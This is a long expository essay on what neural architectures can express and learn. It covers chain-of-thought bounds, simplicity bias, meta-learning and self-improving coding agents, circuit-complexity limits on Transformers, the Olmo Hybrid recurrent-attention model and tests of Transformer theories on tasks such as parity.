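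Writing out intermediate steps does not remove the difficulty. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Transformers seem to need such steps in practice even for multiplication and parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s), although circuit theory suggests that a network of fixed depth could do both without them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small Transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku. Models that periodically replaced their working with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it grew too long. Larger models did better, as Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem suggests, and moving from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference. But they warn that their result for finite-state machines still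 overestimates what Transformers learn.

A calculation helps to show where the difficulty lies. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) sets up a family of next-token rules with one rule for each Turing machine of a given size. Suppose that the machines have 10 states and 3 tape symbols. The table of rules has 30 entries, and each entry has 90 possible values (10 next states, 3 symbols to write and 3 moves), so there are 90³⁰ machines, or about 10⁵⁸. A standard bound, which Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states in a more general form, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

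error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where M is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. Here ln M is about 135. With 7,000 examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that any machine that gets all of them right will be wrong on at most a tenth of new cases. So the data needed are modest, but nobody can try 10⁵⁸ machines, and gradient training comes with no guarantee of finding a good one.

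AM gained little from universality for the same reason. A program in one universal language can run in any other through an interpreter, so its shortest equivalent there is longer by at most a fixed amount. But that extra length gives a blind search far more candidates to try, as with "multiply".

Besides the gradient, networks have training text that can show the intermediate steps, which AM also lacked. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a very simple predictor, whose next-token probabilities are a linear function of its input, can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function if it trains on the right dataset. But the theorem proves only that such a dataset exists. Someone who could write out the right steps would presumably know the procedure already, so the result is better evidence that a network can be taught a known concept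 than that it can discover a new one.

### The expressivity thesis

William Merrill, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, has drawn design advice from this work. His expressivity thesis, stated in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturally occurring problems as possible while remaining trainable and scalable, and that designers should leave the choice among solutions to the optimizer. Merrill and colleagues link this to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), a researcher's blog post, similarly treats new architectures more as ways of removing obstacles to scaling than as tweaks that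 slightly reduce the loss.

The need to train at scale limits expressive power. Assuming another standard conjecture, a network that could solve every polynomial-time problem in a single pass could not divide its work well among many processors, so developers could not train it on enormous quantities of text. Merrill and colleagues look for designs that are more expressive than Transformers but just as parallel, and argue that such designs are possible.

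The thesis goes against the classical textbook advice to restrict a learner to plausible solutions to keep it from fitting noise. Wilson argues that giving the learner a preference for such solutions works better than restricting it to them. Suppose the data lie roughly on a straight line, and the model is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on each coefficient, and the penalty grows with the power of x. If it doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ adds 512 times as much to the penalty as an equal one on x. The model will use the line unless the data strongly favour a curve. In Wilson's tests on three problems, with varying amounts of data, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same size.

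Wilson gives an example from image models. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, so its response should shift when the picture shifts. A vision Transformer does not have this property built in, but after training it can shift its response more accurately than a convolutional network, which introduces errors when it samples the image coarsely. In this case at least, training supplied a property that designers had built into convolutional networks by hand.

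### Why some preference is unavoidable

No-free-lunch theorems show that expressive power alone cannot make a good learner. Suppose a rule labels each three-bit string 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of seven of the eight strings. Those seven labels are compatible with either label for the eighth, so averaged over all rules, any method of guessing it is right half the time. A learner does better than chance only if it favors some rules over others and those rules tend to hold in the world.

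*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that no built-in preference for some solutions over others can suit every problem, but notes the strong case that deep learning is settling on a few widely useful architectures. The usual explanation is that networks favour simple functions, which suit real data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds that even modestly weakening this preference can sharply reduce performance, and warns that too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find.

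The preference for simplicity also depends on the hand-chosen parts. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* traces it largely to activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions such as ReLU inside a network, and finds real tasks for which the usual choices work badly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work by other researchers from the same year showing that Transformers' preference for simplicity is extreme enough that one can construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn.

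One of the rules in those experiments was k-parity, which depends on whether an odd number of k hidden positions in a string of n bits contain a 1. *Sometimes less is more* also cites earlier work in which standard networks learned such rules in about n^O(k) training steps. If the exponent were exactly k, learning the rule for strings of 100 bits would take a million steps for k = 3 and 10²⁰ for k = 10. Such a network can represent the rule and would eventually learn it, but 10²⁰ steps is too many to run in practice.

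### How much a fixed design costs

Researchers often describe a language model's loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are constants that researchers fit to experiments. An architecture that merely wastes weights or data has a larger A or B. One that closes off useful concepts should have a larger E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

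Merrill and colleagues explain how a limit on what an architecture can express could become a cost in training data. They treat language as a large collection of separate tasks. When an architecture cannot express a task, the network may still learn a big lookup table that covers the common inputs. Learning the table takes more examples, but E stays the same if the table eventually predicts as well as the real solution would. Their fits to several architectures showed a clear difference in B and no clear difference in E, which favours the view that design mostly affects cost.

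That evidence is weaker for concepts than for loss. A table that gives the right answers for common lists does not contain the concept of equal length, because it fails on lists it does not cover. A concept that matters for one token in a million would also barely change E.

In online debates about AI progress, some people have estimated, without measuring it, how much efficiency is lost by fixing an architecture in advance. Developers can choose operations that run fast on the best available chips and let training learn how to combine them. A chip that gave half its area to sorting and half to Fourier transforms, a common signal-processing calculation, would be at most about twice as slow at either as a specialized chip. One participant guessed that a general layout would lose much less than a factor of ten on almost any algorithm that people care about. A critic's counterexample was tree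 search, in which a program plays out possible futures, goes back and updates its estimates. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, might manage this only by emulating a general computer, which would be slower by orders of magnitude.

In his doctoral thesis, *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) proves that Transformers and recurrent networks can need exponentially different sizes to compute the same function. If one needs 50 units and the other needs 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, the larger network is impractical to build, so calling the difference a cost understates it. Most useful concepts may not have such a gap, but the theorems show that the penalty isn't small for every function.

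### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If design matters little, networks with different architectures should learn similar internal representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that they increasingly do. Researchers can test this by checking whether items that are close together in one network's representation, such as photographs of dogs and wolves, are also close together in another's.

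Networks that give similar answers may still have different representations. For example, a network with a billion weights could detect dogs quite differently from one with a million. The hypothesis relies on a bias toward simple solutions. If this bias strengthens as networks grow, larger networks have fewer solutions available and should converge.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that this holds across all designs. The 2025 finding that the preference for simplicity depends on activation functions suggests that networks with different activation functions could learn different solutions. Bhattamishra's proofs give a stronger reason. They show that a function that is compact in one architecture can be exponentially large in another, so a preference for small solutions would lead the two architectures to different solutions.

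Convergence would also be weak evidence that the hand-chosen parts do not matter, because popular networks share many of them. Most train by gradient descent, with similar activation functions and often on similar data, so a blind spot caused by these choices would appear in all of them and look like agreement. Two copies of AM that started with different random lists might well have arrived at the same concept of number, since both would have had LISP and CANONIZE.

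## The view that search and learning can replace the hand-chosen parts

Even if the hand-chosen parts matter, people may not have to keep choosing them. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm", which would start from something simple and learn everything needed to produce general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans.

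He contrasts this with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover useful components, such as attention or the Adam optimizer, one at a time. They must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of these components into one machine, but a component that works well with some may work badly with others.

### The pattern behind Clune's proposal

Clune's clearest evidence comes from computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the features too, and the fully learned systems were more accurate and worked on a wider range of tasks. Clune expected learning to replace the hand-designed parts of learning systems in the same way, and pointed out that automated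 searches had already found better image-classification architectures than people had designed.

The same history supports a less hopeful reading, in which learning replaced one hand-chosen part but made another more important. Once researchers stopped designing edge detectors, they put intense effort into designing architectures.

Clune also cites evolution, a simple algorithm that produced the human mind. This shows that an intelligence-generating process can work, but evolution needed what he calls unfathomable amounts of computation. Nobody knows how much less computation a better-designed process would need.

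His programme has three pillars:

- **Architectures.** An outer search proposes networks, trains them and keeps the designs that learn best.
- **Learning algorithms.** An outer process trains a learner on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The result depends on what Clune calls the learner's materials. In a standard recurrent network, only the activations change while it learns a task. Clune and his colleagues also let connections strengthen between units that were active together, which worked better on some tasks that required a lot of memory. He expects searches to choose the materials eventually.
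- **Environments.** An algorithm generates the tasks on which the learner trains. Clune considers this the hardest pillar and the least studied.

POET, a program from Clune's group, was an early attempt at the last of these. It trains simulated robots on obstacle courses, each described by a few numbers such as the width of the gaps. It copies a course, changes the numbers slightly, and keeps the new course if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. POET also moves robots between courses, and a robot trained elsewhere often does better on a course than one that has stopped improving there.

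Changing the width of a gap will never produce a door or a game of chess. Clune proposed having a neural network generate the environments, since a recurrent network can in principle generate any of them. He warned that this might make the space of environments too large to search, in which case researchers could restrict it to simulated physics. AM faced the same problem with LISP.

### Networks that change how they learn

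Louis Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), surveys the substantial literature on the second pillar. Most of this work uses two loops. In the inner loop, a learning algorithm changes a network's weights or memory to solve a task. The outer loop adjusts the learning algorithm according to how well the inner loop performed.

In one experiment, Kirsch trained a Transformer on records of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learning to control a simulated robot. He scrambled the robot's sensor readings and motor commands in many random ways so that the Transformer could not memorise one good way to move. The Transformer then improved by trial and error on other simulated robots without changing its weights. It needed fewer trials than the standard algorithm but levelled off at much lower performance.

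People still designed the outer loop. Kirsch and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, tried to do without one in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), which became a chapter of the thesis. At every step, the network's weights W turn the input into an output and three further quantities: a key k, a query q and step sizes β. The network then changes its own weights:

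W ← W + σ(β) (ψ(v) − ψ(u)) ⊗ ψ(k), where v = Wψ(q) and u = Wψ(k)

Here ψ and σ squash numbers into a fixed range, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, producing a table the same shape as W. The update moves the network's response to k towards its response to q. Because W also produces the next key, query and step sizes, each update can change how later updates work.

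Only a selection rule acts on the weights from outside: the program stores many versions of the network and runs the better-scoring ones more often. On a task with two slot machines, one of which always paid out, it found the right policy in about 40 rounds, but adding random noise to the weights worked equally well. On balancing a pole, networks that modified themselves improved faster than networks changed by random noise, which suggests that selection had favoured networks that were good at changing themselves. Kirsch calls the evaluation minimal and leaves open whether the selection rule is a simple outer optimizer.

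### The regress

Kirsch asks whether meta-learning has gained anything if researchers must now design the meta-learner. They could add another learning loop to design the meta-learner, but someone would have to design that loop too. Every automated search has a search space, a starting point and an outer objective. If people choose these, the limits imposed by their choices may only have moved up a level.

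Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, made a more specific objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He thought that the searches he knew of adjusted settings inside algorithms that people had written and understood, and left the real design work to people. He expected this because automated design suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms tend to rest on a few simple principles, and a single run can take weeks on a supercomputer. A search over learning algorithms therefore gets too few results to specify a complicated design from scratch.

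A commenter offered a counterexample. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had used a search to find loss functions for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. A standard method called DQN trains it with the loss

L = δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q′(s′, a′))

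Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and Q′ is an older copy of the network. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The loss is zero when the estimate equals the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The search built formulas from up to 20 operations, which it drew from a list of 26 kinds. It repeatedly picked 25 formulas at random from a population of 300, copied the best one, usually with one operation replaced, and discarded the oldest formula in the population. It tried about 20,000 candidates in three days on 300 processors. Starting from random formulas, it rediscovered the DQN loss. Starting from DQN, it found

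L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The extra term lowers the estimates, which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate. The search used only simple control tasks and grid worlds, but the new loss also worked on Atari games. On Road Runner it scored 65,516 points, against 39,544 for DQN.

Byrnes replied that he had expected this. Anyone who wanted to run the new algorithm would first have to write perhaps thousands of lines of ordinary code to choose actions, store past experience and carry out gradient descent. The search supplied one missing piece, which by his calculation contained at most 104 bits of information. It could find the DQN loss only because Co-Reyes and colleagues had designed the search language to express existing algorithms.

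His figure looks low, since choosing among 26 operations 20 times takes 94 bits, not counting how they are connected. But even 300 bits is only about 40 characters of plain text. A better objection is that a small piece can still be important. For example, AM began its route to arithmetic by deleting one condition from a short definition.

Byrnes is less convincing about learners such as Kirsch's Transformer, whose weights contain a learning procedure that nobody wrote. Commenters made a similar point about the language model GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its input. Byrnes accepted that an automated search had produced this ability, but doubted that it could keep extending the model's knowledge without further training.

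### Answers to the regress

Moving a choice up a level may still help if the new choice constrains the result less. Kirsch argues that the outer process can be much simpler than the algorithm it discovers, and that it can use data inefficiently if that algorithm then works on many problems. Clune concedes that his approach is "not free of building blocks". It might start, for example, with particular kinds of artificial neuron and with populations of agents in separate niches. He predicts that researchers will need fewer such blocks than on the manual path. However, weaker assumptions leave the search with more useless designs to get through.

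A system might also edit the part of itself that proposes changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of past versions to build on. In that earlier system, a fixed program written by people set what the agent should improve. *Hyperagents* puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single Python program that can rewrite both.

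They tested it on predicting which papers a conference had accepted and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
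| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full version | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early gain came from learning the correct format. The system's advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. Still, it matched that version without human customization, and it mostly failed when it could not edit its improvement procedure.

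Zhang and colleagues point out that a program that can write any Python code could in principle build any computable machine. As with AM's use of LISP, the ability to write any program shows little about which programs the system will find. People also supplied the underlying language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on.

Scoring is the part that self-improving systems most often leave unchanged. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 such systems and found that 69 per cent improved against a fixed target that a machine could check, such as a test suite. A system that could rewrite its own target would need some other way to tell whether the new target was better.

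Some stopping point may therefore be unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies programs that propose changes to themselves and a checker that must accept or reject each proposal in finite time. If the programs are unrestricted and the proposals can adapt to the checker, no checker can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Limiting running time and the number of proposals makes a reliable checker possible, but its guarantee covers only the score measured within those limits, and something outside the loop has to set both the limits and the score.

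*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the inner loop of meta-learning to learning within a lifetime, and the outer loop to evolution. Byrnes notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify everything an adult knows, so people must learn nearly all of it. Their genes largely fix the learning system they use, yet people have still invented concepts such as negative numbers and entropy. A fixed starting point does not by itself prevent a learner from forming new concepts, although it may make some much harder to reach.

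### How to tell removal from relocation

If every learner starts somewhere, a human choice in a system doesn't by itself show that the choice limits the system. A more useful test is to list everything that people still supply, including the search space, the starting point, the tasks, the score, the rule for selecting candidates and any frozen model. Each item is then replaced, one at a time, with an alternative that a sensible designer might have picked, to see whether the system finds something different.

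If a system finds the same thing whatever people choose when setting up its search or learning, they have removed the hand-chosen part for practical purposes. If what it finds depends on those choices, they have only moved the hand-chosen part into the setup. In an intermediate case, the system always reaches the same result but takes longer under some choices, which therefore limit what it can find in a given time.

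The experiments of Co-Reyes and colleagues already include several such changes.

| What people supplied | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Balancing a pole, with or without a moon-landing task as well | The loss included the discount factor γ only when the search used both tasks |
| Training tasks, starting from DQN | One set of three tasks or another | Two different new losses |
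| Starting formulas | Random formulas or DQN | Final training performance was 40 per cent higher from DQN |
| Network size and optimizer | Nothing | Unknown |

The first row shows why the test should compare designs as well as scores. Both searches reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, but they found different rules. By this test, Co-Reyes and colleagues moved part of the choice of objective to the choice of training tasks. The new choice is weaker, since picking two tasks takes less insight than inventing the DQN loss. But people had also put γ on the list of ingredients, and the search decided only whether to use it. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) added new inputs, operations and constants to the language by hand to cover another family of learning algorithms.

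In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues seem to have removed one hand-chosen part, at least for the two tasks they tried. The original Darwin Gödel Machine needed instructions written for each new kind of task, and the new system did about as well without them. The new system still needs the archive, since most of the gains disappeared without it.

The test can mislead in two ways. A system that fails under every setting will appear not to depend on any of them, so the comparison is informative only when the system succeeds. A working search should also find something different when its objective changes, because it is meant to optimize that objective. The harder question about the objective is whether the system could detect that it no longer made sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark for this.

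A system might also outgrow its original choices, which a single comparison at the start would miss. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) suggests asking whether the set of changes a system can reach is fixed or expanding. If it is fixed and quality has a ceiling, returns must diminish. The set can expand even when the model's weights are frozen, because a system can rewrite the code around the model.

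Zhang and colleagues gave their starting improvement procedure 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and the median gain was zero. Procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards produced substantial gains in the same number of attempts. Nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedures rather than the task-solving code that came with them. The system became better at a task it had not trained on, although its language model had not changed.

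## What a fixed architecture can express and what it learns

Theorists know more about the limits of architectures than about those of tokenizers, objectives or optimizers. The sharpest limit concerns state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. Transformers do this badly when they must answer without writing out intermediate steps, partly for mathematical reasons.

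### Five cups and four swaps

In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then moves the cups around. Suppose five cups, A to E, are in a row with the ball under cup A, and cups are then swapped four times.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | C A E D B | 2 |
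| 2 and 4 | C D E A B | 4 |

If the same four swaps are made in reverse order, the ball stays at position 1 through the first three and ends at position 3. A network therefore cannot get the answer by counting how often each swap occurs. This is awkward for attention, which works by averaging.

Any two consecutive swaps make a single rearrangement, though, so there is no need to go through the swaps one by one. For example, swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 always moves whatever was at position 1 to position 5. With enough helpers, one could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take 20.

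### Why one pass is not enough

Complexity theorists sort problems by the logic circuits that can solve them. In the two classes that matter here, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

In NC1, each gate takes two inputs, and the circuit's depth (the longest path from input to output) may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps in pairs fits these limits. In TC0, the depth must stay the same for all input lengths, but a gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. A single threshold gate can compute whether most of a thousand bits are 1. NC1 circuits can compute every function that TC0 circuits can.

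A Transformer that answers in a single pass stays within TC0 if its numbers have only about log n digits for an input of length n. At each position, attention multiplies pairs of numbers, adds up n products and divides by a total. Threshold circuits can do each of these operations in constant depth. The feed-forward layer handles each position separately, so its depth does not grow with n. A 32-layer network stacks 32 such blocks whatever the input length, so the depth of the whole circuit is also constant.

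The shell game with five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1. In 1986, David Barrington showed that simple circuits of fixed depth can translate any problem in NC1 into a sequence of swaps among five objects. If a fixed Transformer could solve shell games of every length, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but as of October 2026 researchers working on Transformers still treated this as a conjecture. The limit on Transformers is therefore an expressive limit only if the conjecture is true. In November 2026 Anthropic settled a related question by publishing a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes that question as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply,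 so it does not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

The theorem also applies only to inputs that are too long for the network's size. If each layer did one round of combining swaps in pairs, about 20 layers would be enough for a million swaps. Yang and colleagues accept such constructions, in which longer inputs need a bigger network, as long as the builder states how fast the size grows. So when a Transformer of ordinary depth fails on a hundred swaps, the theorem alone does not explain why.

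### A layer that can swap

Recurrent networks suit the shell game better because they carry a memory, or state, from each token to the next. Older recurrent networks train slowly because each step must wait for the one before. But if the update is linear, each token multiplies the state by a matrix, and processors can combine these matrices in pairs, as the helpers combined swaps.

Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid, a language model that mixes attention with a linear recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The layer's state is a table of numbers, S, which each token changes as follows:

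S ← α S (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

The network computes the key k, the value v and the numbers α and β from the token. The last term stores v under the key k. The bracket, in which I is the identity matrix, weakens or removes whatever S already held under that key, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, scales down the whole table.

The layer needs the factor of 2 to swap. The bracket multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − 2β, where β is between 0 and 1, so the multiplier ranges from 1 to −1. An earlier version had β in place of 2β, so its multiplier could shrink a stored quantity to zero but never reverse its sign.

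Suppose that two entries of the state hold 5 and 9, and that k = (1, −1)/√2. As β approaches 1, the earlier version turns both entries into 7, their average, and the layer can no longer tell which was which. With the extra 2, the bracket becomes

(0 1)
(1 0)

which turns (5, 9) into (9, 5).

Recurrent layers, for their part, are weak at recall. As with the network that compared the lengths of two lists, a state of fixed size cannot distinguish all long lists, so the network will sometimes return the wrong entry. Unlike the argument about Transformers, this one does not depend on a conjecture. In the 7-billion-weight model, a recurrent layer's state takes about one megabyte regardless of text length, while full attention at a similar size would store about 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

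Some problems need both abilities, as in this short program:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 4, 0, 2, 5, 3
a, c = c, a
a, b = b, a
print(bits[a])
```

The first swap puts 2 into a and the second puts 0 there, so the program prints entry 0 of the list, which is 0. With the two swaps in the other order, a would end up holding 2 and the program would print 1.

Merrill and colleagues call this task state-based recall. They proved that a hybrid can solve it for any number of swaps and any length of list, even if it switches between the two kinds of layer only once. The recurrent layers can track the swaps, and attention can then fetch the right entry. Or attention can fetch all five entries first, and the recurrent layers can then swap them. A network with only recurrent layers cannot do this for long lists, and a Transformer cannot do it for long series of swaps if TC0 and NC1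 differ.

They then trained small networks on programs like this one. The table shows accuracy on the hardest setting, with 128 updates or 128 bits. Guessing would score about 0.2 on state tracking and 0.5 on the other two tasks.

| Network | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | poor | near-perfect | poor |
| Recurrent | near-perfect | 0.68 | poor |
| Recurrent, without the sign change | 0.22 | 0.67 | poor |
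| Hybrid | near-perfect | perfect | near-perfect |
| Hybrid, without the sign change | 0.36 | perfect | 0.57 |

The results match the theory closely. However, the training programs for the two tasks with swaps contained checks that revealed the variables' intermediate values. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable architecture can learn to track state when the training data include that state, which is easier than learning to track it from final answers alone.

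### The comparison at seven billion weights

Swapping variables is a narrow skill, and an architecture that gains it might do worse on other tasks. Merrill and colleagues tested this by training Olmo Hybrid, in which three of every four layers are recurrent, on about six trillion tokens and comparing it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of almost the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, with 49 per cent fewer.

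Other scores were mixed.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mathematics, after mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Finding information in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2024 competition problems, after preference training | 23.5 | 10.1 |

Mid-training is a shorter phase on a different mix of data, and preference training is a late phase that teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. The weak competition results may be due to the late-stage training data, which the developers prepared for Olmo 3 and hardly changed for the hybrid.

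The code scores are more puzzling. The theory's motivating example is following variables through a program, yet code was one of the two areas where the hybrid was behind after pretraining. If better state tracking produced the hybrid's gains, they should probably have appeared in code first.

### Why swapping might help with exam questions

Merrill and colleagues treat language as many separate tasks, and they extend this account to explain gains on apparently unrelated tests. They propose that a network learns the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and that each task takes up some of its weights. When the architecture can't express a task, the network uses a lookup table instead, which takes up more weights.

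Suppose a network needs 1,000 weights to learn a task its architecture can express and 10,000 to learn one it cannot. If the architecture fails to express a tenth of all tasks, the average task takes 1,900 weights, and a network with 1.9 million weights learns 1,000 tasks. If a better architecture fails to express only a twentieth, the average falls to 1,450, and a network of the same size learns about 1,310. Either architecture could have expressed most of the extra 310 tasks, but the weaker one had no weights left for them because it used so many on tables for the tasks it could not express.

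This would explain the MMLU result, but their measurements do not support it very well. In their scaling fits, the hybrid needed less training data than the Transformer (a coefficient B of 83.7 against 94.9) but not clearly fewer weights. They conclude that the evidence best fits the version of their model in which inexpressible tasks need more examples but no more weights. In that version the better architecture frees no weights for other tasks, so the gain must come from the newly expressible tasks themselves. MMLU questions would then have to depend on these tasks more often than one might expect.

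Without the sign change, which makes swapping possible, the small hybrid did little better than guessing on state-based recall. But the sign change gave no visible benefit when Merrill and colleagues trained language models of about a billion weights. On a set of benchmarks, the hybrid averaged 0.669 bits per byte with it and 0.667 without it, where lower is better. The Transformer scored 0.682.

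Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, such as more stable training, or that even the version without the sign change may be more expressive than a Transformer, though nobody has proved this. Consistent with their theory, hybrids that used Mamba, a recurrent layer that cannot go beyond TC0, scored worse than those that used Gated DeltaNet and, at a billion weights, worse than the Transformer too.

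The experiments are still good evidence that hybrids reach a given loss more efficiently, but they are much weaker evidence that the Transformer's limit on state tracking was hurting its performance on ordinary text.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

The circuit argument is one of several theories of what Transformers can do, and these theories often contradict one another. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (October 2026) used seven theories to predict which of 19 tasks would be "easy" or "hard", then trained Transformers on them. The tasks included taking a majority vote of bits, looking up an entry in a list, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths through a graph.

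In their first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on inputs of one size and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They counted a task as learned if at least one of five runs scored 90 per cent, after a correction for guessing, on inputs of size 256. The table gives the number of predictions that matched the outcome.

| Theory | How it models a Transformer | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
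|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks one earlier token | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth without threshold gates | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with threshold gates | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from the start of a text to its end | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
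| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Of the "hard" predictions, 34 of 40 held, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. An "easy" prediction usually means that somebody has found suitable weights by hand or that no proof rules them out, and neither guarantees that training will find them. TC0 also allows circuits that perhaps no Transformer can match.

Some tasks were wrongly predicted to be hard because a theory left out something that real attention does. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all assume that attention selects a few tokens instead of averaging over many, so they predict that majority voting is hard. Transformers learned it easily, and those trained on at most 32 bits could still do it on 256.

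C-RASP makes the opposite simplification. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting how many earlier tokens meet some condition, so they cannot look up a token by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that, for a family of retrieval tasks of size m, a C-RASP program must have size at least about 2ᵐ/m, while one ordinary attention head needs a width of only about m. For m = 30, the program's size must be in the tens of millions, while the head needs a width of about 30. Both kinds of attention are hand-chosen operations, and the difference between them is too large to treat as only a matter of efficiency.

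### Parity

Unlike the shell game, parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) does not depend on order, so counting the 1s is enough. It is easy by the standards of TC0, MPC and BAPO, but the trained Transformers could not compute it.

For strings of eight bits, weights that compute parity are simple to construct. Attention that gives every token equal weight returns the average of the bits, which is k/8 for a string with k ones. A feed-forward layer can then add four narrow tent functions, centred on 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Their sum is 1 when k is odd and 0 when it is even. Yang and colleagues' recipes include both operations.

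There are also only 256 strings of eight bits, so a network could memorise them. Altabaa and colleagues gave theirs 65,536 training examples and presented each one eight times, so it was trained on every string about 2,000 times. Its accuracy on the training data still ended between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent across five runs, at best little better than guessing. The network had not learned the training examples, so its failure was not one of generalization. They conclude that the obstacle is mainly training, so several theories correctly predicted the failure but for the wrong reason.

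Sensitivity offers a better explanation. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, but rarely changes the majority if the string is long. Earlier work had shown that when the answer is this sensitive to the input, it is also very sensitive to the weights. The weight settings that compute parity then sit in narrow, isolated dips in the loss, and the slope elsewhere gives little indication of where they are. The valid long definitions in AM were similarly isolated, so a small edit to one hardly ever produced another.

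A Transformer might still learn parity on short strings with another training recipe, since Altabaa and colleagues used one optimizer, one learning rate and a fixed number of steps. Their networks did learn the parity of two or three fixed positions, although only a few runs succeeded on longer strings.

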